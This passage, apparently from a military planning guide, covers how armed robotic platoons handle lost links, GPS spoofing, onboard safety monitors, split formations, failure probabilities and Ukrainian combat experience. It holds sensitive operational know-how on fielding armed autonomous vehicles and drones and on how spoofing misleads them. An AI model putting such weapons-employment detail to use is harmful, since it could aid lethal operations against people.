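A halt order needs only the authentication check. For any other order, the vehicle stays in its fallback until every check on the list is complete. If the link drops partway through the checks, the vehicle resumes the fallback from the same point.

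On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it should have returned to base but flew northwest instead. It went 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and made it abandon the routine. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter. The Navy then restricted flights and changed the software.

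If that account is right, the Fire Scout had a sensible fallback, but a badly timed message cancelled it without restoring control, leaving the helicopter with no operator and no plan. Throughout, its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, signalled to air traffic controllers that it had lost communications. A separate beacon could do the same for a gun vehicle, though in combat it would also help the enemy find the vehicle.

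The crew should not assume that a silent robot is carrying out its fallback. The Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* on an MQ-1B drone that crashed in June 2015 found that a fuel leak had caught fire and damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls. This damage also stopped the aircraft from flying its emergency route. In 2017 another MQ-1B lost its link at 13,000 feet while apparently working normally. Radar controllers and a fighter crew could not definitely locate it near its emergency route, and the investigation board finished its work without the wreckage. The platoon therefore needs a deadline. If the vehicle is not at the meeting point an hour after the link failed, the platoon treats it as lost and possibly in enemy hands.

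### When the robot has lost its position

Most of these fallbacks depend on the robot being able to work out where it is. If jamming blocks both satellite positioning and the control link, the robot has to estimate its position from its speed, heading and the time since its last good fix, and the error grows over time.

A small drone flying home from a kilometre away at 10 metres per second, in a crosswind of 5 metres per second that it cannot measure, will take 100 seconds and end up 500 metres to one side, possibly over the enemy. A gun vehicle can track its position more accurately because it can count wheel turns. If its error is 2% of the distance driven, it will be 10 metres off after 500 metres, which is accurate enough to find a hollow but not to stay on a narrow track beside a ditch.

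False satellite signals are harder to deal with than missing ones. An enemy who shifts a drone's apparent position 300 metres to the east can make it land 300 metres west of its meeting point while every onboard reading looks normal. The same trick can make a drone fly outside its permitted area while its map shows it inside.

The fallback has to depend on how accurately the robot knows its position. If the error is small, the robot can go to the meeting point. If it is larger, a ground vehicle can halt, or retrace its route by matching current camera images with those recorded on the way out. A drone can fly towards a large landmark, such as a river on the friendly side, and land when its camera shows the water. It can detect false satellite signals by comparing them with its other sensors. If satellite readings show that a drone flying at 10 metres per second has moved 300 metres in two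 seconds, at least one reading is wrong. An enemy can shift the satellite position slowly enough to pass that test, so comparing it with landmarks is safer where there are any.

### The onboard safety monitor

Fallback behaviour starts when a robot loses something it needs, such as its link or a good position fix. A robot that has both can still be heading for the wrong place, and its operator may be too slow to stop it. An onboard safety monitor is a simple, separately tested program that blocks or replaces commands that would break a set limit, and it works without a link.

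In what engineers call the Simplex architecture, a complicated program drives the robot, and a much simpler one takes over whenever the robot nears the limit of what is safe. The complicated program drives well, but nobody can test it in every situation, so the backup is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. *GURU* traces this design, which is older than modern AI, to work by Sha in 2001.

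The gun vehicle's monitor might enforce four limits. The vehicle must stay within 5 metres of its route, drive no faster than 20 kilometres an hour, stop at 10:40, when its task expires, and keep the gun off unless the gunner is holding the trigger. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed and the command the main software is about to send to the motors. It then calculates where the vehicle would end up if it followed that command for one more moment and then braked.

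For the edge of the area assigned to the platoon, the sum might look like this. At 20 kilometres an hour the vehicle covers about 1 metre in the 0.2 seconds that the monitor needs to react, and almost 6 more in 2 seconds of steady braking. If its position could be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor has to act when the map shows the boundary 12 metres away:

1 + 6 + 5 = 12 metres

If jamming raises the possible error to 40 metres, the distance becomes 47 metres. Once the error is larger than the area, no command to drive is safe and the vehicle has to stop.

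While the result stays within the limits, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it blocks the command and sends its own. It makes a ground vehicle brake and turns a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop in the air, back towards the middle of the area. The main software cannot override the monitor, which keeps control until the vehicle is well inside its limits and an operator has released it. If the monitor gave control back at once, the main software would probably head for the boundary again, and the vehicle would jerk back and forth there.

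The gun needs a stronger safeguard than a check on commands. The monitor can control a switch in the firing circuit that stays open unless a fresh signal from the gunner holds it closed, so a broken wire or a crashed program leaves the gun unable to fire. The time limit also needs its own clock, because robots often set their clocks from satellite signals, which an enemy can fake.

All of this depends on keeping the monitor separate. If it shares the main computer, one crash stops both the monitor and the main software. If it reads the same map and satellite receiver, it repeats their errors. The monitor also cannot rely on the main software to report uncertainty, since that software may report high confidence when it is wrong. *GURU* argues that controllability must mean "a check that can refuse an action".

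The monitor would have braked the vehicle that turned towards the squad's ditch almost as soon as it was 5 metres off its route, whereas the driver needed 20 seconds to stop it. But if an operator had entered a route through the ditch, the vehicle would have broken no limit and the monitor would have let it drive on. The monitor also would not stop the gunner from firing at a tractor that was inside the area and that the software had mislabelled as an armoured vehicle.

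The monitor also checks one robot at a time, so three gun vehicles can together block the only road out while each stays within its limits. The monitor's response may also do harm, for instance by braking a vehicle in the open under fire. The unit can make some of these cases rarer by adding limits, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, but each one makes the monitor harder to test, and the monitor is only worth having if it stays simple.

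### When the formation splits

Losing the relay drone may split a formation in two rather than cut off every vehicle. Suppose that at 10:02 one gun vehicle and the small drones can still reach the platoon leader, while the other two gun vehicles can reach only each other. At 10:05 the platoon leader moves the attack from the farmhouse to the barn. The connected gun vehicle gets the new plan, plan 8, but the other two still have plan 7, even though both are working correctly.

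For the first 30 seconds, each group can treat the split as a dropout and carry on. After that, the cut-off pair should stay on the ground that plan 7 gave it and not take over the other robots' work, even if part of the task seems unassigned, because those robots may still be there. The connected group has a person who can choose to take that risk, but the platoon leader has to assume that the cut-off pair is still moving under plan 7 and keep soldiers out of its path. After 10 minutes, the pair withdraws to the meeting point on the same timers as a single vehicle.

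When the groups meet again at 10:12, their maps will differ. Both may have recorded the same tractor at positions 15 metres apart, so that the merged map shows two. The robots should first hold still and compare plan numbers. Plan 8 takes priority because it came from the platoon leader, and it would do so even over a newer plan that a cut-off group made for itself. The robots can then merge their sightings, keeping the time and source of each, and leave a person to decide whether doubtful pairs are the same object. No robot should move to a new position until all of them have confirmed plan 8. Otherwise two may set off for the same corner of the barn while a third crosses in front of them.

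A formation can also plan for being apart. Tian, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *MoRoCo*, describe a system for several operators whose robots explore places where radios reach only a short way. The robots meet in pairs at agreed times and places, exchange maps, and fix their next meeting before they separate. One of them goes back to the operator whenever the operator's information would otherwise become too old. The rule for the next meeting is, in effect:

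meeting time + travel time to the operator ≤ time stamp of the oldest news + permitted delay

If the permitted delay is 120 seconds and the oldest information is from second 40, a robot has to deliver it to the operator by second 160. The trip to the operator takes 30 seconds, so the two robots must meet by second 130. If their tasks would keep them busy until second 150, they drop a task and plan again.

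When an operator needs live video or direct control, some robots form a chain to relay the signal while the rest continue exploring. In simulation, forming the chain took around 40 seconds. Before a robot leaves the group, it meets both of its neighbours so they can arrange to meet each other without it. If a robot misses a meeting, its partner waits 30 or 60 seconds, depending on which partner it is, and then treats the missing robot as failed. In a simulation with ten robots and three operators, two robots failed and the others finished the map within the permitted delays.

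Tian and colleagues also simulated two teams exploring a cave network, with and without scheduled exchanges between the teams. Without the exchanges, the share of the ground that both teams explored rose from 27% to 84%, and the job took 2,433 seconds instead of 1,872. These increases are a fair measure of how much efficiency two groups lose when they work from different information, at least in a search.

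The tests with real machines used four ground robots and two operators in an office. Information took at most 287 seconds to reach the operators, within the limit of 300. That is fast enough to direct a search but too slow to stop a vehicle 12 seconds from a ditch. The tests also didn't include an enemy, who could jam the robots' communications when they meet or wait for them at the meeting place. The system does not let an operator move to a new place while some robots are detached, since those robots might never learn of the move. This restriction is worth copying. The platoon would keep the meeting point where it is until every missing robot has come back or the platoon has given it up as lost.

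DARPA went further in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). In November 2018 it reported on three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. After a mission commander gave them objectives, the drones searched for targets, some of which appeared without warning, and carried out mock attacks together while communications and GPS were denied. The trials are good evidence that aircraft can continue a shared task using the intent they received before the link failed. They are weaker evidence of how often such a group would attack the wrong thing, because the air defences and most of the aircraft were simulated. The results DARPA announced also did not include an error rate.

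### Switching to swarm behaviour

Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose that a formation should work under a central planner while it can and switch to swarm behaviour when it cannot. Each robot in a swarm only adjusts to its neighbours, for instance by keeping a certain distance from them, so the swarm does not depend on any one computer or link. In biology, "facultative" describes something an animal does only when conditions call for it.

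Three kinds of trouble would cause the formation to switch from central to local control. A resource such as bandwidth, battery or computing time may run short. The central link may become a danger because the enemy can locate its radio signals or has taken it over. Or the formation may have broken apart or lost its operator. The software gives each type of control a penalty score and switches only if the central score exceeds the local score by more than a set margin. With a central score of 12, a local score of 9 and a margin of 2, it switches. It switches back only when the local score exceeds the central score by a separate margin, which stops the formation from flipping between the two every few seconds.

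Returning control to the planner is harder than switching to the fallback. If the planner was merely overloaded, it can call the robots back itself. If the robots cannot reach it, they have to agree among themselves when to switch back, based on something they can detect, such as a returning signal. Zhou and Hunt add that the longer the robots work alone, the further their separate estimates drift apart and the more effort rejoining takes. The interval when some robots have switched and others have not is also risky.

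In their formula, the central planner orders the switch to swarm behaviour while it is still available. That works when the planner is slowly running out of computing time. But a jammer can cut the link before the planner sends the order, so each robot would still need its own timer, like the gun vehicle's.

The proposal could also interfere with human override during a suspected takeover of the link, because the robots would reject orders that look abnormal and rely on one another instead. An emergency halt may well look abnormal, since a driver sends it at an unexpected moment and it contradicts the plan. If the platoon used such a system, a correctly authenticated halt should always work, even at the risk that someone with a captured tablet could stop the formation. The robots could still refuse suspicious orders to advance.

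Zhou and Hunt tested only the case of an overloaded planner, and only in simulation. As the workload rose, the program switched from an ideal planner to a rougher one and then to local rules, without flipping back and forth. They took the running times and costs from earlier benchmark results, so no robot, real or simulated, operated under jamming. For now, a platoon could reasonably use local rules to keep its robots from colliding and keep the tasks set by the last plan a person approved.

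### A last resort outside the robot

On 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost their link to an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* stated that the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The Register later wrote that the aircraft had failed to follow its safety protocols. In *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, Harwood reported that the Air Force did not yet know how or why it had lost control of the aircraft.

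The controllers tried repeatedly to restore the link. An F-15E then took off to stop the Reaper before it entered Tajikistan, and its missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the controllers regained control at the last minute and steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside. Nobody on the ground was reported hurt. Regaining the link let the controllers choose where the Reaper crashed, so a crew should keep trying to reconnect with a runaway robot even after somebody has fired at it.

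The Fire Scout came close to a similar end a year later. CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down* reported that Admiral James Winnefeld, who was in charge of defending US airspace, watched it approach the capital and weighed whether to shoot it down or let it run out of fuel and "hopefully crash in a farmer's field". Fighters were about to take off when the Navy regained control, which AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV* puts at 20 minutes after the helicopter began to wander. Waiting worked in this case, but waiting that long would have been unwise with an armed aircraft closer to the city.

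On 5 October 2024, a Russian jet shot down one of Russia's own drones near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The drone was an S-70 Okhotnik, an experimental combat aircraft weighing more than 20 tonnes. BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that analysts thought the Russians had most likely lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. The British Ministry of Defence also judged a loss of control likely, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has officially explained the shootdown, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* says the drone may have been on a live test against Ukrainian air defences.

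If the shot was meant to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands, it came too late, because Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreckage. A runaway aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres every minute, so a commander who wants the wreck to fall on friendly ground has to set the shoot-down line well short of the front.

In all three cases, the means of stopping the aircraft did not depend on its radio, software or fallback plan. To stop its gun vehicles, the platoon could use a shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon, naming a soldier to carry it and a leader to give the order to fire. A runaway vehicle driving at 20 kilometres an hour would reach a village 1 kilometre away in 3 minutes. If the crew spends 1 minute trying to regain contact, 30 seconds confirming that nobody is near the vehicle and 30 seconds getting permission to fire, the soldier has 1 minute left to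 find a clear shot.

That may be too tight beyond the ridge, where no soldier can see the vehicle. Before the attack starts, the platoon can also limit how far a robot can travel. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and has 10 minutes of battery can travel at most 6 kilometres, plus any distance the wind adds. A smaller battery shortens that distance without relying on a communications link, position data or software, but it also gives the drone less time to do its job.

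## Estimate how much of the formation will still work

A robot that carries out its fallback perfectly may be safe, but it is no longer helping with the attack. So before the operation, the platoon leader has to estimate how many robots will still be doing their jobs when the soldiers need them. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimate will be too high unless the leader allows for events that stop many robots at once.

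### When robots fail one by one

Suppose the platoon sends 12 robots, needs 8, and each has an 80% chance of working when it matters. On average 9.6 will work, but the platoon could be unlucky. The chance that exactly i of N robots work is

C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)

where p is the chance that one robot works and C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i robots from N. For exactly 8 of 12 there are 495 ways, and the chance is 13.3%. The chances for 9, 10, 11 and 12 robots are 23.6%, 28.3%, 20.6% and 6.9%. Together they give the platoon a chance of about 93% of having enough.

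Engineers call this a k-out-of-N model. Bjerknes and Winfield apply it to small laboratory robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They take their failure rate from researchers who tracked 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years and found that a robot ran for an average of eight hours before it failed. If failures come at a steady rate, the chance that a robot lasts t hours is e^(−t/8), which is 80% after about an hour and three quarters and 61% after four hours. At four hours, the chance that at least 8 of 12 robots still work is 46%. A planner who assumes 80% should therefore state the period it covers. Enemy fire would shorten that period further.

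The platoon also needs particular robots, not just any eight. Suppose the attack needs two of the three gun vehicles, one of the two four-legged robots, and one of the three reconnaissance and camera drones. If each robot has an 80% chance of working, the chances of meeting these needs are 89.6%, 96% and 99.2%, and the chance of meeting all three is their product, about 85%. A fourth gun vehicle would raise that to 93%, while extra camera drones could not raise it above about 86%.

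### One event that stops them all

These sums assume that failures are independent, so that one robot's breakdown has no bearing on the others. Common-cause failure is one event that disables many robots at once, such as jamming on a frequency they share or a faulty software update. Suppose there is a 15% chance of an event that disables all 12. The platoon has enough robots only if that event does not happen and at least eight robots also escape ordinary breakdowns:

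0.85 × 0.927 = 0.79

| Robots sent | Chance of an event that disables all | Chance that at least 8 work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 93% |
| 12 | 15% | 79% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 100 | 15% | 85% |
| 12 | 5% | 88% |

Adding four robots almost removes the risk of too many ordinary breakdowns, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the shared event, which would disable the added robots too. The platoon's chance of having enough working robots therefore cannot rise above 85%, however many it sends. Cutting the shared risk to 5% raises that chance more than adding 88 robots does.

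Extra robots do help against milder events, because some robots keep working. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of heavy rain, and that mud lowers each robot's chance of working from 80% to 50%. Twelve robots would then be enough 71% of the time, and sixteen would be enough 88% of the time.

The 15% is only an example, and a planner would have to calculate the real figure from the probability of each cause of failure. If jamming has an 8% chance of stopping the formation, loss of a shared relay 4%, a software fault 2% and a failure of the satellite service 2%, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 85%. These probabilities are guesses, but they show which risks are most worth reducing. Here, halving the jamming risk helps more than eliminating software faults.

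Ukraine's forces had such a failure on the night of 24 July 2025. They have thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and rely on them for communications and some drone operations. At 10:41 p.m. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front", as Hunder (2025) reported in *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Service was back by about 1:05 a.m. Brovdi said that during the outage, units carried out combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. According to Polskie Radio, another drone commander told reporters anonymously of postponing several missions.

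The enemy did not cause the outage. Starlink's vice president, Michael Nicolls, blamed a failure of the internal software services that run the core network, according to *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025). Nicolls was admitting a fault in his company's own product, which makes his explanation fairly believable, though a software fault may worry customers less than a successful attack. Brovdi was arguing for more varied communications, so he had some reason to stress the harm. Neither said how many missions failed, so the outage is good evidence of how far one fault can reach but not of how many robots it stops.

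Brovdi later reported another interruption along the whole front, according to UNN's *Commander of the SBS "Madyar" reported on the suspension of Starlink's operation*. If an outage of two and a half hours came twice a year, it would affect about one in a thousand two-hour attacks launched at random times, far below 15%. Jamming is a bigger worry because the enemy can time it to the attack. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded systems that jam the frequencies Ukrainian Starlink terminals use.

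### Robots that do not share a weakness

Keeping any single event from reaching every robot reduces common-cause failure. Suppose each robot carries two links and can work with either, and each link has a 15% chance of failing. If the links fail independently, both fail 2.25% of the time, and 12 robots are enough 91% of the time. No number of robots on a single link could match that. If half the events that knock out one link also knock out the other, perhaps because both use the same antenna mast, 12 robots are enough 86% of the time.

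Dividing the robots between two links can lower the chance that enough of them will work. If the task needs eight robots, putting eight on radio and eight on fibre-optic cable gives about a 76% chance of having enough, compared with 85% if all sixteen share one link. Losing either link leaves eight robots, all of which would have to work. If the task needed only four robots, though, dividing twelve into two groups of six would raise the chance from 85% to 95%. So the platoon should split its robots only if each group could do the job alone.

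Ukrainian crews switch between radio, Starlink, fibre-optic cable and aerial relays, depending on distance, terrain and jamming, according to Bidochko. Robots can also navigate in different ways, some by satellite and others by matching camera images or counting wheel turns. Using different software is harder because each program needs its own testing and training, and two programs trained on the same pictures may both mislabel the same tractor. An easier precaution is to update half the robots a few days before the rest. Buying batteries from different suppliers protects against a bad batch, unless the suppliers use the same factory.

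Operators can also be a shared weakness. In the example platoon, the two soldiers who steer the four-legged robots also fly the small drones, so one shell that hits both soldiers could put all four machines out of use.

Differences between robots can also disappear when the formation most needs them. Zhou and Hunt point out that otherwise identical robots may get their different roles from a central planner, and may all start to behave alike if they lose it. Zhou and Hunt suggest giving the robots a mixture of built-in behaviours that takes over once central control ends.

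In *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) review research on swarms that mix several kinds of robot. They conclude that such swarms withstand trouble better, since anything that disables one of a set of identical robots is likely to disable the rest. But they also note that a mixed swarm may lose an ability if it loses its only specialist, and may split if it loses a relay.

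The review cites a study in which drones trained under simulated jamming succeeded 40% more often than drones using traditional methods. It does not give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 50% to 70% or from 10% to 14%. Another team's drones, which search without sending one another messages, found 77% of victims in simulated disasters. Jamming cannot break up such a swarm, but its members coordinate less efficiently, and nobody can stop them if they also lack a link to an operator.

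Joshi and colleagues favour dedicated relays on high-flying, long-endurance aircraft to limit the damage from relay loss. That may be sensible, but a single high relay is a common cause of failure, so a platoon would want two, with separate batteries and some distance between them. In the review's own simulation, two relay drones let a swarm work further from its base, but the simulation did not measure what happened after the loss of a relay.

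The evidence for mixing robots is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the studies lack standard measures, which makes them hard to compare. Some of the review's comparisons also don't isolate the effect of mixing. In one, the mixed swarm covered ground sooner than the uniform swarm, but it had some faster drones. In another, a drone and a ground vehicle together mapped obstacles better than a drone alone, but two identical drones probably would too. The most convincing example comes from a DARPA contest in underground exploration, where nobody was jamming or shooting at the robots. Dust degraded their cameras but left their laser scanners mostly working.

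Joshi and colleagues also propose a resilience index. It divides performance under each kind of failure by normal performance, then averages the results. The index is useful, but a planner should also look at the separate results. A formation that keeps 80% of its performance after losing a robot, 60% under jamming and 10% after losing its relay would have an index of 50%, which hides how much the formation depends on the relay.

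### Robots that half work

A formation can easily leave a dead robot behind. Bjerknes and Winfield tested the effect of partial failure using ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. No single robot could sense the beacon's direction, but robots that could see the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the whole group towards it. This method needed at least five robots. To keep the group together, each robot turned back towards the others if it had gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid one.

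The researchers made robots fail and timed how long the others took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each kind of failure:

| What failed | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Nothing (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot, completely | 387 s |
| Two robots, completely | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s, in the 6 runs of 10 that reached the beacon |

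A robot that failed completely delayed the group by about a minute, as an obstacle would. A robot whose motors failed delayed it by more than nine minutes, because it kept sending its infrared signal and the others kept turning back to it. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs. In the other six, up to three working robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

Adding robots can make a swarm less likely to carry on. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go to get clear, and more of its robots fail in the meantime. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that getting clear takes 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm, or almost an hour for 40 robots. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, they calculate that a swarm of 40 has only an even chance of carrying on. To have a 90% chance, the swarm could have up to 20 of these robots, or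 up to 70 if each ran for 24 hours on average.

These larger figures are extrapolated from ten robots and are based on the assumptions that every failure is of the worst kind and that a swarm can cope with no more than 10% of its robots failing. The mechanism depends on how e-pucks attract one another, so gun vehicles with human drivers would not crowd around a stranded one. But a formation can depend on a half-working robot in other ways. A vehicle with a broken axle may keep reporting that it is ready, so the shared software keeps assigning it the left side of the farmhouse. Drones that move to stay in contact with one another may hang back to keep a damaged one in range.

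Millard (2016) agrees in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that simply adding robots does not solve the problem and that a swarm must actively deal with failed members. In the platoon, this could be a command for every other robot and the shared software to ignore vehicle 2. The driver should still be able to stop vehicle 2, which can serve as a lookout if its camera works.

Crews should not assume that every damaged robot is lost, however. In March 2026 a Bizon ground robot went to fetch a wounded Ukrainian soldier near Pokrovsk, about 12 kilometres each way. Bidochko reports that a drone hit the robot and that it briefly lost communications, but it completed the 12-hour mission and the soldier survived.

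### What the figures from Ukraine can support

A planner who wants to replace the assumed 80% with a real figure needs to know how many robots set out and how many completed their missions. Ukraine has more experience with ground robots in combat than the US Army, but there seems to be no public completion rate for its whole fleet.

Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, as Farrell (2026) reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports 22,000 for the first three months of the year. These counts leave out failed attempts. They presumably come from Ukrainian official records, and Ukraine's government and robot makers both benefit from high numbers. Units also have a reason to log successes, because the ePoints system that Bidochko describes lets them exchange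 points for equipment. The system verifies completed sorties, which makes invented ones less likely.

Bidochko writes that in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. If that held everywhere, October's total would include about 600 combat missions. The platoon could use the supply figures to plan for a supply vehicle, but they are a poor guide to how a gun vehicle would perform at the farmhouse.

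Losses are even harder to turn into a rate. Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the robot manufacturer Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade working with the company had reported losing two to five ground robots a day. Tencore would profit if armies expected to replace robots often. Vasylchenko's statement also doesn't include the number of trips. If the brigade made 20 trips a day, it lost 10% to 25% of the robots it sent, and if it made 50, it lost 4% to 10%.

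Robot survival varies widely between individual cases. One Ukrainian soldier said his unit had used the same Termit robot for 18 supply trips in a month, totalling 88.5 hours on the move, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. If a robot had an 80% chance of surviving each trip, it would last 18 trips less than 2% of the time, so this one was either very lucky or on safer routes. When another soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, the Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before the seventh brought him back. A planner who took one success in seven as the normal rate would need 15 robots for a 90% chance of a rescue. Both stories probably became public because they were unusual. I expect routes explain much of the difference, but the public figures cannot confirm it.

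Armies also count losses differently. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their Wounded Robot Comrade* describes how soldiers of Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade go out to bring back robots disabled on the way to their positions. Such a robot has failed its mission but may work again next week, and people have to leave cover to retrieve it. Crews also sometimes complete a mission by sacrificing small robots to set off mines, an officer told the Kyiv Post.

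Counts of enemy losses are even less reliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026), but the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November. The two counts can't be measuring the same thing, since the first covers one year and the second covers five. One may include damaged robots, or count the same robot several times. Ukraine also has an interest in reporting high numbers, and neither tally includes how many robots Russia sent.

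Even careful sources can overstate the evidence for a figure. According to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, the General Staff reported that robots have reduced casualties by up to 30%. Bidochko gives what looks like the same figure, but describes it as a 2024 model's estimate of what robots could achieve.

### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with robots and drones alone. The brigade's spokesperson first made the claim on national television, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) repeated it, noting that the date and the positions were unspecified.

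*Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (The Counteroffensive, 2025) later gave a fuller account, based on interviews with the unit's officers. Fewer than 100 people launched about 30 drones and ground robots, with one pilot for each machine. They rehearsed three times, and the attack took one or two hours. They lost no machines to jamming. One ground robot got stuck in mud but was later recovered. Infantry then moved in and secured the position.

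The account does not show that 29 of the 30 machines succeeded. The officers were describing their own achievement, some of the drones were meant to blow up, and there is no result for each machine. The planners had defined success as every drone reaching and hitting its target, so the stuck robot may mean that they fell short of their own standard, even though they took the position. The pilots also watched a shared video feed, and losing it could have disrupted all of them at once. The military would not disclose how the pilots communicated, so outsiders cannot judge how well they had guarded against such a loss.

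According to The Insider, President Zelensky reported in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry. In July, a robot boat carried a gun-armed ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it drove ashore and engaged targets, according to Bidochko, whose account relies on the brigade that carried out the raid. An operation like this needs both machines to work, so if each has an independent 80% chance of working, the pair has a 64% chance. Putting three ground robots on the boat would risk losing all three if it sank.

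A much larger attack near Lyman seems to have failed. Russian Telegram channels reported 28 Ukrainian ground robots, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. The channels, which had an interest in making the attack sound both large and unsuccessful, said Russian forces had repelled it. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) also concludes that the Russian drones won, which is somewhat more credible because Axe was writing for a Ukrainian outlet.

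If each of the 28 robots had an independent 80% chance of getting through, at least 15 would get through in more than 999 out of 1,000 attacks. If the defenders really stopped the attack on its way in, either each robot's chance was much lower or the robots shared a weakness, such as being visible to the same Russian drones. Sending another 28 by the same route would help less if they shared a weakness.

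More autonomy could remove one weakness the robots share, their dependence on the link to their operators. In November 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot completed an autonomous combat mission of nearly 20 kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*. The outlet is pro-Ukrainian, and one success is not enough to estimate how often such missions fail.

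### Noticing that the formation is getting weaker

Once the robots move, any estimate made before the attack begins to go out of date, so the platoon has to watch for signs of trouble. One of the clearest is the same fault on several robots at nearly the same time. Suppose each of twelve robots fails about once in eight hours. If one has just failed, the chance that two or more of the others fail by coincidence within the next minute is about 1 in 4,000. A section leader who sees three drones lose track of their positions within a minute should suspect jamming or a software fault, and should not send up a fourth drone of the same kind until somebody has checked.

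Gradual decline is easier to miss. Messages arrive later, batteries drain faster, robots ask for help more often, and a supply trip that took 20 minutes in training takes 30. None of these would trigger an alarm by itself. The platoon can record normal values during training and have the tablet show how far current values differ from them. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes a predictive approach for swarms, so that robots can deal with a worsening fault before the affected robot hinders the others.

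A robot may also report that it is healthy when it isn't. Its self-test might check that the gun's motor turns but not that the sight still lines up with the barrel. A relay might keep showing the last good status of a vehicle that has since burned out. A captured robot can also send normal reports. Bjerknes and Winfield warn that partial failures may be very hard for other robots to detect, and a robot with a faulty sensor may be unable to detect its own fault.

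The platoon can check a robot by telling it to do something that somebody else can see. For example, the gunner turns the turret ten degrees, and the operator of a camera drone confirms that it moved. For a check by radio alone, the tablet can send a random number that the robot has to include in its reply, so an old stored message won't pass. This proves that the robot is answering now, but not that its gun works. At 15 seconds each, checking ten robots takes two and a half minutes of somebody's attention, so it makes sense to start with the robots that the next step depends on.

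The most tempting shortcut is to count the robots that are still moving. Twenty minutes into the attack on the farm, the platoon might look like this:

| Robots | Sent | Still moving | Able to do their job | Needed for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun vehicles | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Four-legged robots | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance and camera drones | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Munition-dropping drone and loitering munitions | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
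| Total | 12 | 10 | 7 | |

Ten of the twelve robots are moving, but one gun vehicle has a jammed gun and another has lost the video its gunner needs to aim, so the squad would cross the yard with half the covering fire it expected. The platoon leader should compare the last two columns for each kind of robot, using thresholds that the branch plan sets in advance.

Counting movement can also make a formation look weaker than it is. A gun vehicle parked behind a wall with a clear view of the yard can be doing what the platoon needs even if it hasn't moved for an hour. According to the Lowy Institute, one Ukrainian robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days.

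## Write the plan for carrying on without the robots

If the next step needs two gun vehicles and only one can do its job, a careful count shows the platoon leader the shortfall, but the squad waiting at the yard wall still needs to know what to do next. People improvise badly under fire, so those instructions have to be in the order before the attack starts.

### List the jobs and find a substitute for each

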